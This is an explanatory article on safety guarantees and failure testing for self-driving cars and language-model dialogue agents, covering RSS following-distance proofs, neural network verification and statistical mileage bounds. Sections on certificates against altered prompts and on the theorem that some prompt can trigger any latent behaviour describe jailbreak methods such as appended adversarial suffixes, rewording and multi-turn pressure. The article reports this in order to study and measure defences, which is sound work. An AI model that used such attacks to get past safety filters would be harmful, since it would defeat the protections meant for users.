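# Safety guarantees and failure testing for self-driving cars and dialogue agents

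## The systems, the terms and the argument

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving in a car, so that no human has to be ready to take over immediately. A dialogue agent, such as ChatGPT or a companion app, is a product that uses a language model (a program that generates text) to converse with people.

Both kinds of system are now in wide public use. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs more than 500,000 paid driverless trips a week in 15 US cities, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. This figure excludes trips by its Chinese rivals. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to Kantrowitz's *OpenAI*, a November 2026 interview with a ChatGPT product lead.

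Nobody can prove how a self-driving car or dialogue agent will behave in every situation it will encounter. Engineers use the term "assurance" for the work of building justified confidence in a system without such proof. Critics say companies release these systems without systematically searching for cases where they fail. The companies answer that they do test, and that keeping a good driverless car off the road also leads to deaths.

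### How a driverless car works

The software in a driverless car repeats four steps many times a second. First, it turns raw signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. This step is called perception. Second, it predicts where each object may go over the next few seconds. Third, it plans a path and a speed that make progress, obey the traffic rules and keep clear of the listed objects. Fourth, it sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor. Errors in one step carry over into later steps. If perception misses a cyclist, the planning software can work without error and still produce a path that hits the cyclist.

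Not all companies divide these stages in the same way. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" that it trains on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical settings, called parameters, are determined by training on examples. When a single network turns camera images into steering commands, it may not produce an intermediate list of objects that engineers can read and check.

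SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a human must supervise at all times, and at Level 3, a human must take over on request. At Level 4, which includes driverless robotaxis, the system drives without a human driver but only under set conditions. At Level 5, it would do so anywhere a person could drive.

Those set conditions are the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances that engineers designed the ADS to work in. A narrower ODD usually makes the ADS safer but less useful. Waymo's cars did not take freeways in San Antonio in October 2026, so the airport run in KSAT's *Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?* (2026) took 31 minutes, compared with about 15 by the usual route in light traffic.

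Experience in service can also shrink the usable domain. The Bulgarian newspaper Сега reports in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, citing repeated entries into active construction zones, and that Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every market that had them.

An ODD is also useful only if the car can detect when it has reached the ODD's limits. A rule against flooded roads, for example, requires the car to tell a flood from a wet street. Waymo paused its San Antonio service after one of its cars drove into high floodwater, and the company told KSAT that it had since updated the software to detect floodwater better and audited flood-prone areas.

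### How a dialogue agent is made

Developers build a dialogue agent in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the parameters of a neural network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including abuse and bad medical advice. In post-training, they train it further on examples of good answers and on judgments by people or other models about which of several answers is better. This makes helpful replies and refusals of certain requests more likely, but it does not give the model rules it must follow.

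The company then builds a product around the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before each conversation, such as an instruction to answer only questions about a bank's accounts. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check the user's message or the draft answer and block it if it looks dangerous. Two products can share one model and behave quite differently, so testing the model alone does not test the product. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) argues more generally that testers should also design cases for the model in combination with the other components, because errors can compound in ways that isolated tests do not reveal.

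A general-purpose dialogue agent has no boundary as firm as an ODD. Its developer can tell it to decline a topic, but users can type anything, for as long as they like. Failures can now also have consequences beyond the conversation, such as a wrong booking. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that browse on their own cloud computers, sign in to accounts with the user's permission and pay for purchases once the user confirms.

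### Why ordinary software assurance falls short

With ordinary software, an engineer writes down a requirement, writes code to meet it and tests the code. When a test fails, somebody can usually find the responsible lines. Learned drivers and dialogue agents don't allow this, because the behaviour that matters comes from millions or billions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand, and it depends on what the training data contained. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for decades, reports that his team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones.

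More data would fix that one, but others would remain, because the inputs are open-ended and much of the difficulty lies in combinations of ordinary things. For example, a pedestrian might rest a hand on the pole of a stop sign, or a construction worker might hold a pole with a stop sign on it. Both scenes combine a person, a pole and a sign, but the car should stop and then go in the first, and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign in the second. Koopman describes the distribution of such situations as heavy-tailed, meaning that each is very rare but there are so many that together they matter. Hypothetically, if 100,000 different situations each occurred once in 100 million miles, a car would meet one of them about every thousand miles.

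Test results describe only the version tested, so an update can make them out of date. Retraining a network to correct one behaviour can alter others, and changing one sentence in a system prompt affects every later conversation. Retraining may also fail to correct the behaviour. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes unwanted behaviour harder to remove.

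### Hazard, failure and risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car entering a junction on red or an agent giving a wrong drug dose. A failure is behaviour that the system's specification forbids, and a failure case is a specific situation that produces it. The failure rate is the number of failures per unit of use, such as a million miles. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

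A system can fail without causing harm, as when a car runs a red light at an empty junction. Such a failure still matters because, in Koopman's words, "Getting lucky doesn't scale." Failures also vary in severity. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that a vision system's misclassifying a can on the street matters far less than its misclassifying a pedestrian, but a plain accuracy score counts both errors equally.

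Harm can also arise when nothing has broken. Engineers have long had methods for faults such as a dead sensor or a crashed processor. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", where every part works as built but the design is not good enough for the scene in front of the car. Engineers who use the standard classify each scenario by whether it is known to them and whether the system's behaviour in it is hazardous.

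| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The team has identified the scenario and the system copes | The team knows that the system does not cope |
| **Unknown** | The system would cope, but nobody has checked | The system would fail, and nobody knows it yet |

Engineers shrink the known-unsafe area by redesigning the system or by cutting the scenario out of the ODD. The unknown-unsafe area is harder to shrink because nobody can list what is in it. Testers can move scenarios out of it by discovering them, and they can estimate how much remains by driving in ordinary conditions. The standard does not cover chatbots, but the same division fits them well enough. Chatbots have no ODD to limit their input, so they presumably have more unknown scenarios.

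### Three meanings of "guarantee"

People who argue about guarantees for these systems often mean different things by the word. The strictest kind of guarantee is a proof that, for a system *f*, a set of inputs *S* and a requirement *R*, *f(x)* satisfies *R* for every *x* in *S*. A proof doesn't rely on sampling, and if its assumptions hold, no input in *S* can violate the requirement. But those assumptions can be narrow. For example, a proof that a car's planner never steers into an object on its list doesn't cover a cyclist whom the perception system failed to add to that list.

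A statistical bound is weaker but often easier to achieve. An example is 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some number ε. The bound holds only if the tested situations are a fair sample of those the system meets in service and the system has not changed since testing. Ordinary machine-learning tests are rarely enough to establish such a bound. Developers usually score a model on a held-out test set, which contains examples they kept back from training but often drew from the same source. Rostamzadeh and colleagues stress that such a score provides no guarantee about behaviour after deployment.

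Companies and regulators also use the word "assurance" for a reasoned argument. The formal version is a safety case, which is a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It can draw on proofs, test statistics, safeguards and engineering judgement. A reviewer may accept all the evidence and still dispute the conclusion, so even a good safety case is not a guarantee in the strict sense. Such a guarantee follows from stated assumptions, either by proof or with a stated statistical confidence.

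### The argument for failure search

The critics' case against current practice comes down to five steps:

1. Tests of average behaviour miss rare failures.
2. At large scale, rare failures become regular events.
3. No proof is available that would rule them out.
4. Developers therefore need to search systematically for failures before release.
5. Developers often do not do so.

Simple arithmetic supports the first two points. If a dialogue agent fails badly in one conversation in 100,000 and its developer samples 10,000 ordinary conversations, the chance that the sample contains no such failure is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. After release, a failure that affects one weekly ChatGPT user in a million affects 1,200 people a week, and at 500,000 robotaxi trips a week, a one-in-a-million event happens about once every two weeks.

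The clearest early statement of the argument is *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They imagined a company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. Such a company should not release a car that fails more than once in 100 million miles. To be reasonably confident of meeting that limit by random testing, it must drive the car at least 100 million miles. In general, showing by random testing that a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε trials. They proposed instead to test the situations where a learned model predicted failure. In simulated driving, this method found failures in a median of 198 times fewer runs than random testing.

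The threshold in that example is stipulated and strict. American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles and far more nonfatal crashes, so they would fail it badly.

A looser version of the argument circulated on AI safety forums in the early 2020s to explain why self-driving cars seemed stuck while image and text models improved quickly. It held that benchmarks measure average performance, while driving requires a very good worst case. At one death per 100 million miles and a guessed 100 decisions per mile, human drivers make one fatal error in ten billion decisions. A research project of the time that aimed for highly reliable text generation reached about 99.997%, or one error in about 33,000. The comparison is suggestive at best, because counting deaths makes human decisions look more reliable than they are. Most bad driving decisions kill nobody, because someone else brakes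 or the driver corrects a moment later.

These texts now belong to an earlier period. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that Waymo had passed 500,000 fully autonomous rides a week and that the number had doubled in less than a year. The argument was therefore wrong if read as a forecast that learned drivers would stay in the laboratory, but its sampling arithmetic still holds. Fleets now produce more real miles than anyone testing a driverless car had in 2018, so part of the evidence that was missing before release can be collected afterwards.

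The move to step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. A search may find no failures because it was done poorly, and a collection of failure cases does not by itself give a failure rate. The premises would equally support a slow, closely monitored release, a narrower ODD or better safeguards. Even Koopman, a critic of the industry, thinks there are too many rare cases to catch them all. He cares whether companies catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk. He wants more serious attention to remote assistants, the staff a robotaxi contacts when its software has low confidence. He also wants companies to fix problems before they cause harm, and notes that aviation did not become as safe as it is now by waiting for planes to crash.

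Developers dispute step 5 on substantial grounds. They do test their systems, and they can generate driving situations in bulk. Baidu, which runs China's largest robotaxi service, launched a simulator in November 2026 that can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day for training, The Straits Times reports. Delaying deployment also harms people. Waymo (2026) claimed in February that its cars had 90% fewer serious-injury crashes over 127 million fully autonomous miles. If that figure is roughly right, a company that holds its cars back for another year to search for failures must take into account the people human drivers injure in the meantime.

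That reply is serious but has gaps. The crash figure comes from the company itself. Running a large volume of simulation is not the same as searching for failures, and at Baidu's top rate 100 million miles would still take more than four years. The point about lives also depends on a comparison with the crash rate of human drivers in comparable places. Conversation has no agreed equivalent, so a dialogue agent's developer cannot simply use the robotaxi company's defence.

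## What can be proved about a car or a dialogue agent

A safety proof starts from three things. The specification defines which behaviour counts as a failure. The model of the system describes what the car or program does with each input. The model of the world describes what else can happen, such as how hard the car in front may brake or what a user may type. The conclusion is certain, but only for a system and a world that match their models.

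Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) write in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* that no amount of testing can formally guarantee that a system will behave as its designers want. Safety is much easier to prove for a car than for a dialogue agent, because engineers can define a collision in terms of positions and speeds, while nobody has an equivalent definition of a harmful reply.

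### A following distance with a proof

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They try to prove that a car that follows these rules will never cause a collision. No proof can show that it will never be in one, because a car with traffic on all sides can't stop other cars from swerving into it.

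RSS takes its standard of blame from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. It turns five everyday rules into formulas: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

The rule about hitting cars from behind is the easiest to follow in detail. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it reasonably might, at a rate *B*. The rear car takes a response time *ρ* to react, and in the worst case it is speeding up at a rate *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b* until it stops. If the rear car starts at speed *v* and the front car at speed *w*, the smallest safe gap is:

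*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*

For example, suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of up to 2 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more and the front car at 8 m/s² or less.

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *vρ* | Distance the rear car covers at its starting speed before it reacts | 10 m |
| ½*aρ*² | Extra distance from speeding up during that time | 0.25 m |
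| (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* | Rear car's braking distance from its new speed of 21 m/s | 55.125 m |
| *w*²/2*B* | Front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | 25 m |

The safe gap is therefore 40.375 m, or about two seconds of travel. When the formula gives a negative number, because the front car is much faster, any gap is safe.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, but it also accounts for collisions while both are still moving, because the rear car brakes more gently. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

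This covers one braking event, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to a whole trip by induction. A situation becomes dangerous when the gap falls below *d*, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. When the danger begins, the gap is still just large enough for this response to work. The car therefore returns to a safe gap or stops without a collision, and a stopped car may not set off until the gap is safe. The same argument applies to every later dangerous moment, however long the trip.

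RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only when both the sideways and lengthwise gaps are unsafe, because two cars cannot collide otherwise. If every car on a multi-lane road responds properly, there are no collisions. Junctions and merging lanes need further rules about priority. On a road where all lanes have the same geometry, a car can work out its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, because the required responses never conflict.

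### What the theorem assumes

The rear car can't know how hard the car ahead is able to brake. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops five metres earlier than the formula allowed for. In the worst case the rear car then hits it at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h. Small changes to the assumptions move the safe gap a long way:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
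| No change | 40.4 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 56.5 m |

Cautious parameter values make the proof hold in more real situations, but they also produce a car that blocks traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values, since setting them means deciding what drivers may expect of each other.

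The theorem is also about blame, as the model defines it. In the example above, a robotaxi that brakes at 7 m/s² for a plastic bag has broken no rule, because the car behind should have allowed for braking of up to 8 m/s². If that car hits it, the robotaxi is blameless under RSS, but its passenger may still have a neck injury. A fleet could satisfy the theorem and still be in more crashes than human drivers.

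The largest assumption, as in any proof about a planner, is that perception is correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing separately, with statistics. They require at least two independent subsystems capable of detecting each object, and they claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a target of one fatality per billion hours.

That figure is so small because it assumes the subsystems fail independently. If each of two subsystems misses an object once in 30,000 times, and the misses are unrelated, both miss it about once in a billion. But dense fog can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time, and then multiplying their miss rates gives the wrong figure. RSS is probably most useful as a check on a learned planner, since the RSS rules apply however the planner works internally.

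### Proofs about neural networks

Extending the proof to perception requires proving a property of the neural network that does the perceiving. An ordinary test runs one input at a time, while verification covers a whole set of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. It computes limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed for any input in the set. If every output within those limits is acceptable, the property holds for the whole set.

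The simplest technique, interval bound propagation, passes ranges instead of single numbers through the network layer by layer. For example, suppose a tiny network has an input *x* between 0 and 1, two neurons that each copy *x*, and an output equal to one copy minus the other. The true output is always 0, but the method tracks only that each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so it computes an output range of −1 to 1. This range is correct but too loose to prove that the output stays below 0.6. Kohli and colleagues describe a tighter method of their own as "sound but incomplete", which also applies to interval bound propagation because it never certifies a false property but may fail to certify a true one.

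One remedy is to split the input range. If the method handles 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 separately, the output limits shrink to −0.5 and 0.5, which is enough for the proof. Another is to track how neurons depend on the input, so that *x* − *x* cancels out. The tool α,β-CROWN combines both. It won the 2025 edition of an annual contest for such tools, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

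The computation needed for splitting grows quickly. A common type of neuron outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged, so a verifier may have to consider both cases. With 300 such neurons, there are up to 2^300 combinations. Good tools rule out most of them without checking each one, but one competing team notes that a single verification problem can still take several days.

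Because a false proof matters so much, a correct proof or a genuine counterexample earned 10 points in the contest, while a wrong answer lost 150. Verifiers themselves have bugs, and two of the 25 benchmarks existed to expose them. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as "an open problem".

ACAS Xu, one of the oldest benchmarks, suggests where the approach works well. It is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. When researchers first checked ten safety properties of these networks, the runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2025 contest allowed just under two minutes for each. Because each of the five inputs has a physical meaning, engineers can write a rule such as "in this region of positions and speeds,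 do not advise a left turn".

Camera images are much harder, and the contest's vision benchmarks are modest beside anything in a car:

- The object detector was a cut-down version of a well-known system called YOLO, working on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property was that at least one of its boxes would still find the same object after slight changes to the pixels.
- The traffic-sign networks took images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. The organisers of that benchmark picked three photographs for each network and checked changes of various sizes around them.
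- Two vision transformers, which use the same type of architecture as language models, had two or three layers and classified only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly.
- The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, faced properties that ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them.

Faster tools would help with size but would not solve the specification problem. Small changes to one photograph are easy to define, but a passenger cares whether the network reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one, and nobody can write a formula for that set of images.

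One benchmark tries to get around this by using a second network to generate the images. The generator takes five numbers, the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of the road. The verifier then checks that the first network estimates roughly the right distance from this picture. The result applies to road scenes, which is what engineers want, but only to those the generator can produce. Someone still has to show that the generator matches what a real camera records.

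### No formal definition of a harmful reply

A specification for a dialogue agent can't list every forbidden reply, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 possible replies of 200 tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an "oracle", which is anything that labels a reply as harmful or harmless, such as a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Every guarantee built this way is therefore about the oracle's labels.

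Whether a reply is harmful depends partly on things outside its text. The lethal dose of a painkiller is routine information for a nurse but dangerous for someone in a crisis, and the agent often can't tell which of them is asking. Nazeri and colleagues' definition also requires that a reply, once harmful, stays harmful whatever comes next. This suits a robot that has hit a wall better than it suits conversation, where a good answer may state a dangerous myth in its first sentence and correct it in the second.

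Human judgement doesn't remove the difficulty. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a statistical framework for certifying language models using imperfect automatic judges. According to its ethics statement, the human annotators' biases carry over into the certificate, and statistical validity is not the same as moral correctness.

Narrow tasks can avoid this problem. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language model systems, includes a medical specification that generates multiple-choice questions from a database of drugs and diseases. Each question asks which drug treats one disease but is unsafe with another. The database supplies the correct answer, so no one has to judge whether a reply is acceptable. But the result covers only questions in that format, not conversations in which patients describe their symptoms in their own words.

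The verification contest also had a benchmark for conversation, safeNLP, which contains two very small filters. One handles questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other handles medical queries. Each sentence was rewritten in variants with the same meaning, and a language model turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers, treated as a point. The smallest box was then drawn around those points. A proof shows that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model.

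### Certificates against altered prompts

The clearest provable defence for language models is against attacks that disguise a harmful request by adding text to it. In 2023 such attacks often appended apparent gibberish to the request, which made the model comply. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a procedure that works on top of any filter for harmful prompts.

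The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt and on every version made by deleting between one and *d* tokens from the end. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these. Suppose *d* is 20 and an attacker has added 15 tokens to the end of a harmful request. Deleting the last 15 tokens leaves the original request, so the attack fails if the filter would have caught that request.

The theorem guarantees that, for any added ending of up to *d* tokens, the procedure detects at least as large a share of harmful prompts as the filter detects without any additions. A filter built on the Llama 2 language model caught 92% of 520 harmful test prompts, so its certified detection rate is 92%. Kumar and colleagues also tested a smaller classifier trained for the purpose, which caught all 120 harmful prompts. Without the erasing step, a 20-token attack got every harmful prompt past this classifier.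 With the erasing step, the procedure still wrongly rejected few harmless prompts, accepting 97% with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with the smaller classifier.

Checking takes much more computation when the attacker can put the extra tokens anywhere. A 30-token prompt has about 768,000 ways to delete up to six scattered tokens, compared with six ways to delete up to six from the end. Even with the small classifier, checking for six scattered tokens took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

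Rewording is a bigger gap. The theorem covers additions to a request that the filter already recognises, but not the same request put in different words, spread over several messages or presented as fiction. It also concerns only the detection of bad prompts, so it offers no guarantee against a dangerously wrong answer to an innocent question.

### Certificates with a stated probability

Other researchers certify how often a model produces harmful output instead of trying to rule it out. Nazeri and colleagues do this for one fixed prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so anyone with access to these probabilities can multiply those of the tokens in a reply to get the reply's exact probability. If a search finds harmful replies with a combined probability of 0.001, the model's chance of giving a harmful reply to that prompt is at least 0.001, with no sampling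 error. Nazeri and colleagues find such replies faster by shifting the model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful text.

Searching for harmful replies can prove that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe, because the replies that the search hasn't reached may also be harmful. An upper limit on the probability of a harmful reply has to come from random sampling, and it holds with a stated confidence rather than certainty.

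Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, apply sampling to whole conversations. They took harmful requests from a public collection, linked those with similar meanings, and defined several random processes for choosing a sequence of them, including one that adapts to whether the model has just refused. They drew conversations from each process and had another model judge the replies. The resulting certificate for each process is a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a conversation drawn from that process contains at least one reply the judge labels catastrophic.

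For the worst of the 2025 models the researchers tested, the lower number was as high as 70%. They designed the process to lead towards harm, so this figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but it can still be used to compare models under the same pressure. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were the safest, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 the riskiest. A different process or a stricter judge would give different but equally valid numbers.

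Conformal risk control aims to keep a system's error rate below a chosen limit by letting it decline to answer, using a set of labelled examples to decide when it should. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports that, at strict limits, the most powerful of three methods certified 80 of 716 configurations, or 11%. Its certificates were reliable, with one violation among 409 across five repeated runs, but they went to the easy tasks. Output in a rigid data format was certified without any refusals to answer, while a set of open factual questions got no certificate even when the permitted error rate was 20%. *C-SafeGen* combines a similar statistical guarantee with a filter that checks the claims in a reply while the model is still writing it.

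Safety guarantees weaken as conversations get longer. If a model stays safe in each turn with a probability of at least 0.95, whatever the attacker does, the guarantee for ten turns is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. For 50 turns it is about 0.08. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to slow this decline in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* by grouping similar conversation states and certifying each group separately. In their numerical example, this raises the guarantee for 20 turns from 0.12 to 0.24, which is still too low to justify releasing a product.

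Their other improvement looks doubtful. It relies on β, the minimum probability that a turn is safe and also preserves most of the remaining safety margin. They state that the guarantee improves when β is larger than the minimum probability that a turn is merely safe. But β can't be larger if both numbers are exact and cover the same states and attackers, because every turn that meets the stricter condition is also safe.

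The formal guarantee is also narrow. In the experiments it covers changes of up to five characters to a reference message, but real attackers change the meaning. The values of β come from sampling, although they must hold for every safe state and every permitted attacker for the theorem to apply. The tested models stayed safer than the certified bounds, even under attacks that changed the meaning, which is encouraging as test evidence but is not part of the proof.

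### Is every trained model breakable?

Wolf, Avnery and Shashua (2023) prove within a theoretical framework, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompts will trigger it, and that longer prompts make it more likely. Training that makes a bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore doesn't make a model safe against deliberate attack.

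A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model is a blend of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one, and the bad component has a weight of one in a million. The user then writes a sentence that the bad component is twice as likely to produce as the good one. If the model treats the text as evidence about which component is active, the odds of the bad component double. Twenty such sentences multiply the odds by about a million, so the next sentence is about as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one.

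The toy version assumes that the model behaves like a blend of this sort, that the two components differ in ways a prompt can exploit, and that the user can write enough text. A real network may respond differently to long, suspicious prompts, particularly if its developers trained it on them.

The theorem shows that a prompt exists, but it may be hard to find. Developers can limit the length of conversations. They can also place filters around the model, which the theorem doesn't cover.

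Removing the behaviour completely is the obvious way around the theorem, but it looks out of reach. Nazeri and colleagues note that the probability of a harmful reply is rarely exactly zero, even after safety training. Wang and colleagues assume that any model will produce catastrophic output in some conversation, so they measure how often this happens. The theorem is best read as a reason not to promise that a model can never misbehave. It gives no failure rate, so it can't show that a particular product is too dangerous to release.

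### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed that developers of high-stakes systems should supply a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. The certificate would show that the system meets the specification within that model, either with certainty or up to a stated probability. The proposal has the same structure as RSS but is meant for systems that might run a power grid or design a drug.

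Most of the scepticism concerns the model of the world. Even for two cars in a single lane, RSS needs an assumption about braking that other drivers can violate. An agent that books travel, gives medical advice and writes code affects the world in many more ways, and a proof would have to account for all the ones that matter. Writing the specification is no easier. A theorem that a system causes no harm is worth little if the definition of harm came from a classifier that misses some kinds of harm.

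Supporters reasonably answer that a proof needs only limits that the world stays within, not an accurate prediction of what will happen. RSS assumes only that the front car won't brake harder than a certain rate, and a regulator can measure how hard cars brake and choose a cautious figure. This approach is therefore plausible for physical systems with well-understood limits, but poorly suited to dialogue agents, because nobody knows how to put a comparable limit on what a sentence may lead its reader to do.

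## How many miles or conversations a statistical guarantee needs

Without a proof, a developer can still run the system many times, count the failures and work out how high the failure rate could be. The simplest case is a test with no failures. Suppose the system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 95% confidence, the tester rules out every *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, so:

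*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure supports a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000, though the true rate may be far lower.

If the test produces a few failures, the limit comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. When the expected number of failures is *μ*, the chance of seeing *k* or fewer is e^−*μ* × (1 + *μ* + *μ*²/2 + … + *μ*^*k*/*k*!). The tester sets this chance to 0.05, solves for *μ* and divides by *n*. For zero failures, *μ* is 3.00, so the limit is 3/*n*, as before.

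### Deaths on the road

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a driverless fleet needs about 275 million miles without a death. Every death raises the requirement:

| Deaths | *μ* | Miles needed to show parity |
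|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

A company can't keep driving until its results satisfy a row of this table, because checking more than once raises the chance of passing by luck. If it checks at 275 million miles and, after one death, again at 435 million, a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

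Showing that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Human drivers would have about 124 deaths over that distance, and the fleet about 99. The gap has to be that large because chance alone can easily move a count of 99 up or down by ten.

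In 2016 these distances looked impractical, because a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to drive the first 275 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle). Three months earlier, Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million, so the fleet was adding about 17 million miles a month and presumably passed 275 million in July.

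Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found no fatal crashes in the reports that companies must file with federal regulators for July 2021 to December 2024. At least two fatal crashes followed in 2025. In January, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

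In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, died after running into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian. A second car hit the rider after the first impact and drove off, Boing Boing (2025) reported. Waymo's federal report, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, gives the same account of the first impact. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of the company's more serious crash reports up to mid-March 2026, also includes this death. There may have been a third death. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), a machine-written summary, mentions a fatal collision without details.

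With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the fleet's death rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. Human drivers would average about three deaths over that distance, and a fleet with the same death rate would have two or fewer about 43% of the time. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would reach the target of 578 million miles around the end of 2027, but another death would raise the target again.

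The human figure includes deaths in crashes that the other driver caused. Another driver ran into the Waymo in both fatal crashes, so leaving out those two deaths would be fair only if the human figure left out such deaths too.

The comparison is also unfair to Waymo because it mixes two kinds of crash rate. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash per 200 miles driven, but each car has been in one crash per 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's rate is the second kind, because it counts only the fleet's own miles. Waymo points out that comparing it with the first kind makes the fleet look worse than it is. The 1.09 figure divides all deaths by all vehicles' miles, so the fair benchmark for a fleet's involvement in fatal crashes is probably higher.

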